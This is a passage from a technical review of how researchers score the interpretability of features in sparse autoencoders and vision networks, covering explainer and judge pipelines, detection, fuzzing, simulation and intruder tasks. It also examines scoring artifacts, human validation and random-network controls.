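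About three quarters of the papers did not state which reference collection they used, although the choice affects how well coherence matches human judgement. The two image scores are also poorly documented. A team that follows their printed formulas literally will get numbers that it can't compare with the published ones.

The Machine Interpretability Score is better validated than coherence was in 2021, because its developers tested it on individual units and on a prediction made in advance. But those tests covered neurons in networks that nobody had trained to score well. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that training networks to raise the score could produce models that score well but remain hard for people to understand. Anyone who trains a network that way would need to repeat the human test on the resulting features.

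## Scoring written explanations with language models

Researchers mostly score the features of language models through written explanations. One language model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a feature and writes a sentence about what they share. A second model, the judge, uses only that sentence to predict the feature's activation on new passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the explanation's score, and researchers usually treat it as the feature's score too.

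### Writing the explanation

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version of this pipeline that later studies have followed. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a language model and recorded where each feature was active. Their explainer was Meta's Llama 3.1 70b. For each feature, they gave it 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed.

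The explainer's description of a feature depends on which passages it is shown. When it was shown only the passages that activated one feature most strongly, it described the feature as responding to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activations also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The explanation based on these passages mentioned all three and was less unified, but the judge's accuracy on new passages rose from 74 to 93 per cent.

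For another feature, the wider sample hid the pattern. The strongest examples led to an explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 89 per cent. Examples from the whole range led to a vague sentence about prepositions and articles, which scored 54 per cent, close to guessing. On average, though, sampling from the whole range gave better scores.

### Testing the explanation on new text

Suppose a feature responds to "late" when it means "dead", as in "her late husband", but not when it means "behind schedule". The explainer describes the feature as "the word 'late'", which is too broad. Researchers could test this explanation in several ways.

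In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge predicts the activation at every token:

| Token | Her | late | husband | was | often | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's prediction | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The score is the Pearson correlation between the two rows, which is 0.63 here. With the better explanation "'late' meaning dead", the judge would predict 10 for the first "late" only. The score would then be 1, even though the true activation is 8, because correlation ignores differences in scale. Real studies calculate the score over many passages, usually a mixture of the most activating ones and random ones.

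In detection, the judge predicts whether each passage activates the feature anywhere. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, spread evenly over the range of activations, and 100 non-activating ones, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. The faulty explanation would score almost perfectly, because few random passages contain the word "late". If all the non-activating passages were about late trains, the judge would misclassify them all and the score would drop to about 50 per cent.

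In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the explanation. In the example sentence, the judge would correctly accept a mark on the first "late" and reject one on "often". Only a mark on the second "late" would expose the mistake, and random marks rarely fall on such a word.

Purity is the share of activating passages that fit the explanation. If 95 of 100 activating passages contain "late" and the others contain "deceased", the faulty explanation has a purity of 95 per cent. Purity can't reveal the mistake either, because it counts only activating passages, and passages about late trains don't activate the feature. It also depends on the activation threshold, and was far lower among the weak activations of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature than among the strong ones. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use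 the term differently, for how often documents with similar feature activations belong to the same scientific field.

These methods can give the same explanation very different scores. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised the right verbs when they were marked, but such verbs are so common that their presence does little to help predict which passages activate the feature. An explanation about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because it is easier to recognise a marked address than to predict which parts of it activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend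 using more than one method.

### The cost of each method

Detection and fuzzing became popular largely because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features with 100 passages each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70b | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
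| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens in its own input, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide. Without these probabilities, simulation costs about 30 times as much as detection. The gap may be wider in practice, because simulation scores were higher with Claude than with Llama, while detection and fuzzing gave similar results with both, and token-by-token simulation with Claude costs about 370 times as much as detection with Llama.

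### Finding the passage that does not belong

A poor explanation can give an understandable feature a low score. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by using no explanation. They adapted the word-intrusion task that Chang and colleagues used for topic models. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The four passages have their active tokens marked, and the intruder has random tokens marked. The judge has to identify the intruder, and random guessing would be correct 20 per cent of the time.

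The two researchers answered the human questions themselves for 105 features from a small language model. They were right 64 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent when the activating passages came from the top of the activation range. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30 per cent. People who had not designed the task might do worse.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores and were usually somewhat lower. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two researchers' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, though each feature had only three to five questions.

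It is less clear that leaving out the explanation improves agreement with people. In a separate comparison of methods, human scores correlated at 0.75 with the model's intruder scores, 0.77 with fuzzing and 0.48 with detection. Fuzzing did as well as intruder detection even though the people had done the intruder task. A method that needs less computation, using a small model to measure the similarity between passages, reached 0.78. The paper's conclusion ranks this method below intruder detection, although its table shows the reverse, but differences this small mean little with 105 features.

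Intruder detection removes the explainer and its prompt from the measurement, and features that people can recognise but not easily describe can still score well. However, it produces no description, so anyone who wants to use the feature still has to write one and test it. A judge could also find the intruder for the "late" feature by noticing that "late" is marked in all four of the other passages, without working out which sense of the word matters.

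A high intruder score, like a high explanation score, doesn't guarantee that the feature has one meaning. Suppose a feature responds equally often to Korean text and to HTTP requests, and the judge recognises both. The four activating passages split two and two with probability 3/8, and all four match with probability 1/8. In both cases the intruder is the only passage unlike any other, so the judge can identify it. With probability 1/2, the passages split three and one, and the judge has to guess between the intruder and the single activating passage of its kind. The expected score is 3/8 + 1/8 + ½ × ½, or 75 per cent, which is above the human average in the study.

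Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activated the feature, but one activated it at a different strength. If features responded to the same thing at every strength, the judge would have to guess. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70b found the odd one 51 per cent of the time. For many features, then, the weakest responses differ noticeably from the strongest.

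### The choices behind a score

Two papers can both report an "interpretability score" and mean quite different measurements. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, for example, test a new way of training sparse autoencoders with a form of detection, as do Wang and colleagues, but the details differ:

| Study | Passage length | Passages per feature | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | 32 tokens | 200 | Llama 3.1 70b |
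| Jin and colleagues | Up to about 20 words | 15 | GPT-5-mini |
| Wang and colleagues | 128 tokens | 8 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |

The source of the text determines which features can be scored. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent never fired on their 10 million tokens. On a collection closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1 per cent never fired. The features that did fire scored about the same on both collections, so in this case the choice of text mainly affected how many features could be scored.

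Passage length matters for features that depend on distant context. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token passages to miss such features, although changing the length slightly made little difference to the typical score.

The non-activating passages probably matter most, as the "late" example suggests. Most features fire on less than 0.1 per cent of text, so random passages are nearly always about something else. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a particular context. They suggest taking harder non-activating passages from text that activates similar features.

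A weak judge model can give good features low scores. In the intruder task, Llama 3.1 8b was right only 27 per cent of the time, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.52, compared with 0.76 or more for the larger models.

The explainer's prompt can favour one kind of feature over another. Wang and colleagues compare ordinary dictionaries, trained on single tokens, with dictionaries trained on averages over longer stretches of text. They tell the explainer to describe the topic, style or purpose of whole passages and not to look for a trigger word. This suits the new dictionaries better than the ordinary ones. The "late" feature, for example, might get the explanation "obituaries and family history" and a low score. Jin and colleagues instead direct the explainer to the activating words and to details such as capitalisation.

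The formula for the score also varies. On a balanced set, a judge that accepts every passage as activating has an accuracy of 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues instead use the harmonic mean of the share of activating passages the judge accepts and the share of non-activating passages it rejects, which gives that judge a score of zero.

### Checking the judge against people

Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted passages that activated the corresponding feature. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Because people rated explanations rather than predicting activations, these figures don't show whether a person would have given the same answers as the judge.

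Jin and colleagues compared human and model predictions more directly. Three annotators each wrote explanations for 30 features, then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate each feature, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3 per cent of the time. Yet the correlation between the human and model scores averaged only 0.74, and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

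The two figures can differ because the match rate compares individual predictions, while the correlation compares the scores of whole features. Suppose a person and a model judge ten features, with 15 passages for each, and get this many right:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
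| Model | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

If each difference comes from a single passage, they gave the same answer for 146 of the 150 passages (97.3 per cent). The correlation between the rows is only 0.74 because the features' scores are so close together that one answer can change their order. If the scores had been spread evenly from 6 to 15, the correlation with four such disagreements would have been about 0.98.

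The real scores were probably similarly close together, since four of the five kinds of dictionary that Jin and colleagues tested averaged between 0.91 and 0.93. Easy passages also raise the match rate. In the example they print, the explanation is about round shapes, and at least nine of the 15 passages contain no word for a round shape, so almost any judge would reject them. If all the disagreements in the study fell on the hardest third of the passages, the match rate there would be about 92 per cent.

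The match rate is therefore good evidence that GPT-5-mini can stand in for a person on passages like these. The correlation of 0.74 is the relevant figure for ranking features, but it is imprecise. With 30 features, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87. Random error may have lowered the correlation, since each score rests on only 15 answers. Neither the match rate nor the correlation would justify choosing between the new training method, which averaged 0.924, and the one it builds on, which averaged 0.921.

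*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports how often GPT-4o and human annotators agreed, but not the correlation between their ratings. GPT-4o rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently a feature's strongest examples follow one pattern. On 100 features, it gave the same rating as the annotators for 91, differed by one point for seven and by two points for two. But the dictionaries in the paper's main comparison had average ratings above 4, so if the checked features were similar, two judges who gave almost everything a 4 or a 5 would often agree by chance. *ScopeSAE* also compares how people and GPT-4o sorted features into four types. The percentages in each type were similar, but they could match even if people and GPT-4o disagreed about every feature.

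In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings of a model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with those of two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders. The researchers rated explanations of 40 features without seeing the judge's ratings or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's, and they agreed with it on whether an explanation was good enough in 38 and 37 cases. Agreement on 38 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 83 to 99 per cent. On a larger set, a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, agreed with the judge only 80 per cent of the time.

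This expert check covers only the rating of how well an explanation connects what activates a feature with the feature's effect on the output. Liu and colleagues test predictions of activation without a judge. They have a language model write sentences that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and similar ones that should not, then run them all through the network. For the faulty explanation "the word 'late'", sentences about late trains would fail to activate the feature and expose the mistake. The method still depends on the language model to write sentences that reveal such mistakes.

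### What these scores miss

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that researchers need to evaluate the dictionary as a whole. Its features should be "atomic interpretable units" that correspond one-to-one with concepts and cover all the concepts that matter. Every feature should fire on some input, but only a few should fire on any one input. The paper identifies several gaps in prediction scores, which test only some of these properties.

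If a judge only has to predict whether a feature fired, the test can fail to reveal that an explanation is incomplete. Suppose a feature responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Both are rare, so a random sample of text may contain neither, and a judge given an explanation that mentions only Socrates will correctly answer no every time. Paulo and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. If half of the activating passages were about Los Angeles, the judge would miss them and the explanation would score only 75 per cent.

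Yes-or-no answers also ignore how strongly the feature activates. One remedy is to divide the range from zero to the feature's maximum into ten equal bins and have the judge predict which bin each activation falls into. But if most activations lie between 1 and 9 and a single one reaches 100, nearly all activations land in the lowest bin.

The paper's alternative, DAME, gives the judge an explanation of a feature and three passages, one each with low, medium and high activation. The judge must rank the passages by activation, and only a completely correct order counts, so random guessing succeeds 1/6 of the time (17 per cent). The researchers tested DAME on 80 artificial features by comparing the correct explanation with one that swapped the medium and high cases. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, while the binned method did so for 67 and yes-or-no methods for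 at most 22. The test shows that DAME can detect mistakes about activation strength, but it does not show how common such mistakes are in real explanations.

DAME can also penalise good explanations. Given the explanation "Arabic script", a judge can tell which passages activate a feature, but not which of two Arabic passages activates it more. A judge who always identified the weakest passage and guessed the order of the other two would score 50 per cent. A feature with several meanings can still score well, since its explanation can list them all.

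Another gap comes from averaging over features as if they were equally important. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures a feature's dominance, meaning its average share of the total activation on an input. Across more than 600 dictionaries, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8 per cent on DAME, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is statistically clear but small, and a score based only on the dominant quarter would be less than two points below the plain average. However, the difference was 5.9 points for BatchTopK, a common design, so the dominant features are worth reporting separately.

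Scores for individual features also can't show whether two features are duplicates. In one dictionary for the language model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test text, but only seven times together. Yet their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations had a similar effect on its output. A judge could accurately predict each feature from its own explanation, so the dictionary would get full credit for two concepts.

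## Checking whether items can be answered without understanding the feature

A score reflects understanding only if the judge has to understand the feature to answer correctly. The way a program chose the images or marked the tokens can leave accidental clues in the items, and a judge can use these to answer without knowing what the feature responds to. Finding a clue doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because judges may ignore it, or it may raise all the scores equally and leave comparisons unchanged. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that a clue exists, that judges rely on it, and that it changes a conclusion.

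### Elimination in the forced-choice task

In their control experiment for *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues replaced the panel of nine strongly activating images with images ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, so people who relied only on that panel should have scored 50 per cent. For neurons from ResNet-50, 62 people got 60.0 per cent of 2,480 trials right (95 per cent interval 58.1 to 62.0). For ViT-B/32, 46 people got 53.6 per cent of 1,840 trials right (51.3 to 55.9).

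In one of their example trials, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the neuron is not a corn detector. This is enough to solve the trial, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common.

The weak panel is the most likely source of the extra correct answers. Borowski and colleagues found that people were close to chance without any references, so the query images alone reveal little. The middle-ranked images may still contain faint hints about the neuron. People may also pick whichever query resembles those images, in which case the control underestimates how often they can answer correctly by elimination. Using the weak panel as the only reference would avoid both problems.

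In other tasks, the query images contain clues to the answer. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a plain square over a different part, and asked which copy still activated the unit more. People were right about 67 per cent of the time with reference images and 60 per cent without them. Two simple rules reached 63 per cent: choosing the copy with less of the main object hidden, and choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area. Without the no-reference condition, the reference images would have seemed to raise accuracy by 17 points, from chance at 50 per cent, instead of by 7.

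### Two corrections, two rankings

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, people scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the score from their control, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so the ranking reverses. Another common correction divides the same difference by the room left above the baseline:

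corrected score = (accuracy − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

This gives 0.23/0.40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.264/0.464 = 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which is nearly a tie.

The right correction depends on whether people also understand the features in the items they can solve by elimination. The earlier formula for removing lucky guesses, k = 2 × accuracy − 1, implies that people knew the answer to 66 per cent of the ResNet-50 items and 60 per cent of the ViT-B/32 items, by whatever means. The same formula implies that elimination alone could supply 20 and 7 per cent of the answers. The share of items that people could have answered from understanding the feature is then:

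| Assumption about the items people can solve by elimination | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| They understand the feature in none of them | 46% | 53% |
| They understand it as often as in other items | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| They understand it in all of them | 66% | 60% |

Subtraction matches the first row, apart from a factor of two, and division matches the second. The third row restores the original ranking. It is plausible because a feature with a clear theme may be easy both to recognise and to rule out. We can't tell from the control which row is right, because someone who could solve an item both ways gives the same answer as someone who could solve it only one way.

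The reversal is also statistically uncertain. Colin and colleagues did not report how people did on the original trials in their new experiment, so the subtraction combines baselines from one study with scores from another. After subtraction, ViT-B/32 leads by 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 if we allow for the sampling of neurons and the error in both baselines. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 9-point lead for ViT-B/32 to a 2-point lead for ResNet-50. The control is good evidence against ranking networks by small differences in raw accuracy, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable than ResNet-50.

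A team that keeps the forced-choice task should run the control on the same items, with people from the same pool, and choose the correction before seeing the results. If the ranking depends on the correction, the team should report both versions. The localizability task avoids the problem, since it has no second image to rule out.

Larger differences are less likely to disappear when trials are matched by category. When Colin and colleagues ran such trials for *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, the lead of their algorithm's directions over single neurons grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points.

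### Is ruling things out a form of understanding?

A defender of the task could reply that someone who knows a neuron does not respond to corn knows something true about it. If the claim is only that people can predict which images activate the neuron, it shouldn't matter whether they recognise what the neuron responds to or rule out what it doesn't.

Knowing what a neuron ignores deserves some credit, but the forced-choice task gives it far too much. Suppose a collection has 1,000 equally common categories of image, and corn is one of them. Knowing that the neuron ignores corn predicts its response to one new image in 1,000. In the forced-choice task, the same knowledge can be enough to answer an item, because the weak panel and the wrong query both come from the bottom of the same ranking and often show the same kind of thing.

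Experimenters can draw the wrong query at random from all the images that do not activate the feature, so that partial knowledge helps people eliminate it only as often as it would with ordinary images. To support the stronger claim that people know what a feature responds to, experimenters should choose a wrong query that resembles the right one in everything except the feature. If the feature responds to a bird's foot gripping a branch, the wrong query could show a bird in flight.

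### Scoring text without reading the explanation

Language-model judges usually see one passage at a time, so they can't answer by ruling out a second one, but the program that builds their items can leave other clues. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* looks for these clues with explanation-free rules, which can use the positions of the tokens, which tokens are marked, and which passage each token belongs to, but not the explanation or the words.

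The main data are 1,001 scoring runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. They cover 500 randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. The judge decides whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the explanation, a task called fuzzing. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating passages the judge accepts and the share of non-activating passages it rejects. Guessing therefore gives 0.5.

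The language-model judges averaged 0.838. A rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969.

The rule works because the program uses different methods to mark the two kinds of passage. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the highest one. In a non-activating passage, it marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with nonzero activation in the activating passages, rounded up. Suppose the "late" feature has an activation of 8 on "late" in "her late husband" and an activation of 1 on "husband". Both tokens are active, but only "late" reaches the threshold of 2.4. If the other activating passages are similar, each activating passage gets one mark and each non-activating passage gets two. One of the stored features shows this pattern, and counting marks gives the correct answer for all 25 of its items. Across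 all the GPT-2 runs, activating passages average 1.9 marks and non-activating passages average 3.6.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the rule uses n and they are not given it. But other rules do well without n. Accepting every passage with fewer marks than the run's maximum scores 0.905. Accepting every passage whose marks form one unbroken stretch scores 0.924, and this rule uses only the item itself. Both rules were devised after looking at the data, which tends to inflate their scores, but they also beat the judges on 500 new features, scoring 0.902 and 0.913 against 0.844. On 27 runs for a newer model, Gemma 2, the first rule's lead was too uncertain to show that it beat the judges, and the second rule did worse than they did.

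Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so the study had to reconstruct them using a version of the original software. The software reproduced the recorded order of the items in all 2,030 stored runs the study used. This is strong evidence that the reconstruction is right, although nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version the site used at the time.

### Position and order

The position of the strongest response can also reveal the answer. The program cuts the stored passages to 17 tokens so that the feature's peak falls in the middle. In 91.3 per cent of the activating passages, the peak is on the ninth token. In the simulation task, where the judge predicts the activation of every token, a rule can predict 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest.

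Order matters in the data that OpenAI released in 2023 with its explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The file for each neuron lists the five most activating passages first and random passages after them. A rule can predict 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for everything else. Both rules score higher than judges that read the explanation:

| Clue | Task and measure | Explanation-free rule | Judge with the explanation |
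|---|---|---|---|
| Number of marks | Fuzzing, balanced accuracy | 0.969 | 0.838 (several language models) |
| Position of the peak | Simulation, correlation | 0.720 | 0.478 (Jev) |
| Order of the passages | Simulation, correlation | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

Jev is a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. The rule in the last row uses the order of the passages in the file. GPT-4 never saw them in that order, so it could not have used this clue. The rule shows what a judge that did see the order could learn from the data.

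The rule also exposes a weakness of the measure, because it earns credit without identifying a single active token. Take two passages of four tokens, with true activations of 0, 8, 0, 0 in the first and 0 throughout the second. A judge that predicts 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gets a correlation of 0.38. The correlation r splits into two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − h²) + r_b × η × h

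Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between passages, and h² is the same share for the predictions. In the example, η² is 1/7, and h and r_b are both 1, so the first part is zero and the second is √(1/7), or about 0.38.

It is fair to credit a judge for picking the right passage if the explanation enabled it to do so. But a judge that only picks the right passage hasn't identified which token the feature responds to, and the combined correlation, r, doesn't separate these two abilities. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4, and 0.027 of that lead came from differences between passages. Reporting the within-passage correlation, r_w, alongside r shows whether a judge can also tell tokens apart within a passage.

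EleutherAI's current scoring program, delphi, no longer centres the peak by default, but it introduces another clue. In every non-activating passage of 32 tokens, it marks the token at position 24, counting from zero. Only 4.3 per cent of activating passages have a mark there, so a rule that rejects any passage with a mark at that position scores 0.978. Detection rules out clues of this kind because it shows passages without marks.

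### When a score counts as evidence

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it meets two conditions:

- With the real explanation, the judge scores higher than the best explanation-free rule on the same items.
- With a shuffled explanation, meaning one that belongs to another feature, the same judge does not.

Explanation-free rules reveal only clues that someone has thought of, but a shuffled explanation can expose a clue that nobody has listed, because a judge that still does well with the wrong explanation must be getting its answers from somewhere else. Paulo and colleagues had already used shuffled explanations as a baseline when scoring explanations of how features affect a model's output.

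The average score of 0.838 on the stored GPT-2 runs fails the first condition, but the condition is strict, and a judge that ignored the marks and carefully applied a decent explanation would fail it too. Failing therefore means that the score on these items can't rule out the simpler account. It doesn't show that the explanations are bad or that the judges cheated.

The second condition is weak when the items contain a strong clue. If the best rule scores 0.969, a judge could pass both conditions with 0.98 for the real explanation and 0.96 for a shuffled one, even though the real explanation adds only 0.02. Researchers should therefore also report the difference between these two scores. They should fix the list of rules in advance, because the best of many rules will score well partly by luck.

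A blank explanation is not a safe substitute for a shuffled one. The same study trained a small text model to predict which tokens in the stored passages activate a feature, given the feature's explanation. The model had never seen a blank explanation in training, and it kept only 12 per cent of its score when given one, compared with 31 per cent when given a shuffled explanation. The larger drop may therefore partly reflect the unfamiliar input rather than dependence on the explanation. A second copy, trained without explanations, reached 83 per cent of the first model's score, so most of the score was available from the passages alone.

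### Removing the clues

The remedy for the marks is to give both kinds of passage the same distribution of marks, for example by copying the marks of an activating passage onto a non-activating passage of the same length. A short formula shows why this works. Suppose 80 per cent of activating passages have one mark and the rest have two, while 10 per cent of non-activating passages have one mark and the rest have two. The total variation distance D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, here ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. The best balanced accuracy that any rule can get from the number of marks is:

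½ × (1 + D) = 0.85

If the distributions are identical, D is zero and every such rule scores 0.5. The same holds for rules that use the positions of the marks. On the stored GPT-2 features, matching the marks reduced the counting rule's score from 0.969 to 0.499.

Cutting each passage at a random offset fixes the position problem, because the peak can then fall anywhere. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* did this for 49 features with 64-token passages, and predicting the middle token then gave a correlation of only 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and 0.285 of the 0.331 came from differences between tokens within a passage. Llama 3.1 8b, an open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both judges clearly used the explanations. The second condition still needs some allowance for random error,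 because the best fixed position scored 0.015, hardly more than Jev's 0.013 with shuffled explanations.

The way passages are cut can make the positions of the peaks predictable. The researcher's first attempt drew each offset only from the range that the surrounding text allowed. This made peaks too common near the ends of the passages, so the researcher discarded it before scoring. Joining four of the old passages together also failed, because the peaks then fell in the middle of each piece, and a rule that predicted those four positions did slightly better than Jev. Recalculating the activations also requires giving GPT-2 the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Without it, the first real token took up most of the feature's activation, and the recalculated activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when the special token was included.

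Each remedy removes only the clue it targets. In the Gemma 2 runs, the peak could fall anywhere in a 127-token passage, so predicting the middle token was useless, but counting marks still scored 0.981.

### Whether judges use the clues

A clue that a simple rule can exploit may have no effect on a language model that relies on meaning. This can be tested with activating passages in which the clue points to the wrong answer. In the stored runs, the middle token of an activating passage is nearly always marked. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted passages without this mark 24 percentage points less often than other activating passages from the same run. For Llama 3.1 70b the difference was 3.6 points, which is compatible with zero. Gemini probably relied on the position of the mark to some extent. The unmarked passages could be harder items, but they should then have been harder for Llama too. These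 passages are also rare, at about 3 per cent of activating passages.

Neither judge seems to have used the number of marks. Both accepted activating passages about as often, or slightly more often, when these had as many marks as the non-activating ones. The score of 0.969 obtained from the number of marks therefore shows how well the items can be answered using that clue, but doesn't explain how these judges got their scores.

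Changing only the marks is a better test. Llama 3.1 70b scored 0.861 on the original items, and matching the marks changed its score by −0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Gemma 3 27b's score rose by 0.028, though we would expect it to fall if the clue had been helping. That result is less reliable because a quarter of Gemma's replies were unreadable. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge that showed the clearest sign of using a clue, was no longer available for the test.

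### Whether the clues change a conclusion

Papers mostly use these scores to compare dictionaries, explainers or features, so the clues matter mainly if they change the ranking. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found no case in which they did.

Paulo and colleagues reported fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.73 for one of 16,000, both trained on the same language model. Counting marks worked slightly worse on items from the larger dictionary, so a judge relying on counts would have narrowed the published gap, not created it. Matching the marks hardly affected Llama 3.1 70b's comparison, changing the gap by only 0.004. But the test doesn't confirm the published order, because Llama's score on the original items was 0.025 higher for the smaller dictionary, with an interval that included zero.

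The comparison of explainers supports the same conclusion. With Jev as the judge, explanations by GPT-4o mini scored 0.098 higher than those by GPT-3.5 Turbo on the centred passages and 0.062 higher on passages with random offsets, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

A large change in scores after a clue is removed may have another cause. Jev averaged 0.478 on the centred passages and 0.331 on the new ones, which removed the position clue but were also longer and included a larger share of random text. When the researcher varied length and centring separately, shorter passages raised the score by 0.084 and centring changed it by −0.006, so removing the position clue did not cause the drop.

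Jev also ranked the features similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Its scores on the centred passages correlated less strongly, at 0.51, with the scores of the rule that predicts the middle token. Using a criterion fixed in advance, the researcher concluded that the study had not shown any harm to the ranking, but the criterion may not be sensitive enough to detect such harm. The researcher planted a position clue in real passages, which raised Jev's scores by 0.063. The criterion did not detect any harm in 200 simulated trials with the clue in half of the features. The planted clue barely changed the order of the features, so there was little to detect, and nobody yet knows whether the criterion would detect a clue that did reorder them.

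## Testing the score on cases where the answer is known

Researchers can test an interpretability score on cases where they already know the answer. In a negative control there is nothing to find, so the score should be low. In a positive control the researchers know what the feature responds to, so the right explanation should score high and a wrong one lower. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out that researchers must know the concepts in advance to check directly whether each feature stands for one concept. For ordinary features in a language model, a score is indirect evidence.

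### Networks that have learned nothing

If a score reflects what a network has learned, it should fall when someone replaces the learned weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

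- random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- random weights, except for the learned embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- the model as it was before training started
- the trained model with noise as its input, so that a token gets a new random vector every time it occurs.

They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of every version, picked 100 random features from each, and had Llama 3.1 70b write explanations and judge them by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

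In the largest model, the average scores of the trained and random-weight versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near 0.5. The paper shows these averages as curves, but it also prints the scores of some randomly sampled features. These are the averages for ten of them per version, two from each of five layers:

| Version of Pythia-6.9b | Average score | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|
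| Trained | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Random weights, learned embeddings | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Noise as input | 0.51 | 0.56 |

With so few features, the gap of 0.09 between the trained and random-weight versions is less than two standard errors.

Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens in its strongest examples, and is zero if a single token accounts for all the activation. In layer 16 of the random network, a feature that responds to the word "record" has an entropy of 0.001, and its explanation scores 0.969. In the same layer of the trained network, a feature that responds to numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers in addresses, has an entropy of 0.414, and its explanation scores 0.957. The scores are almost equal, although only the second feature depends on context. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while most features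 of the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

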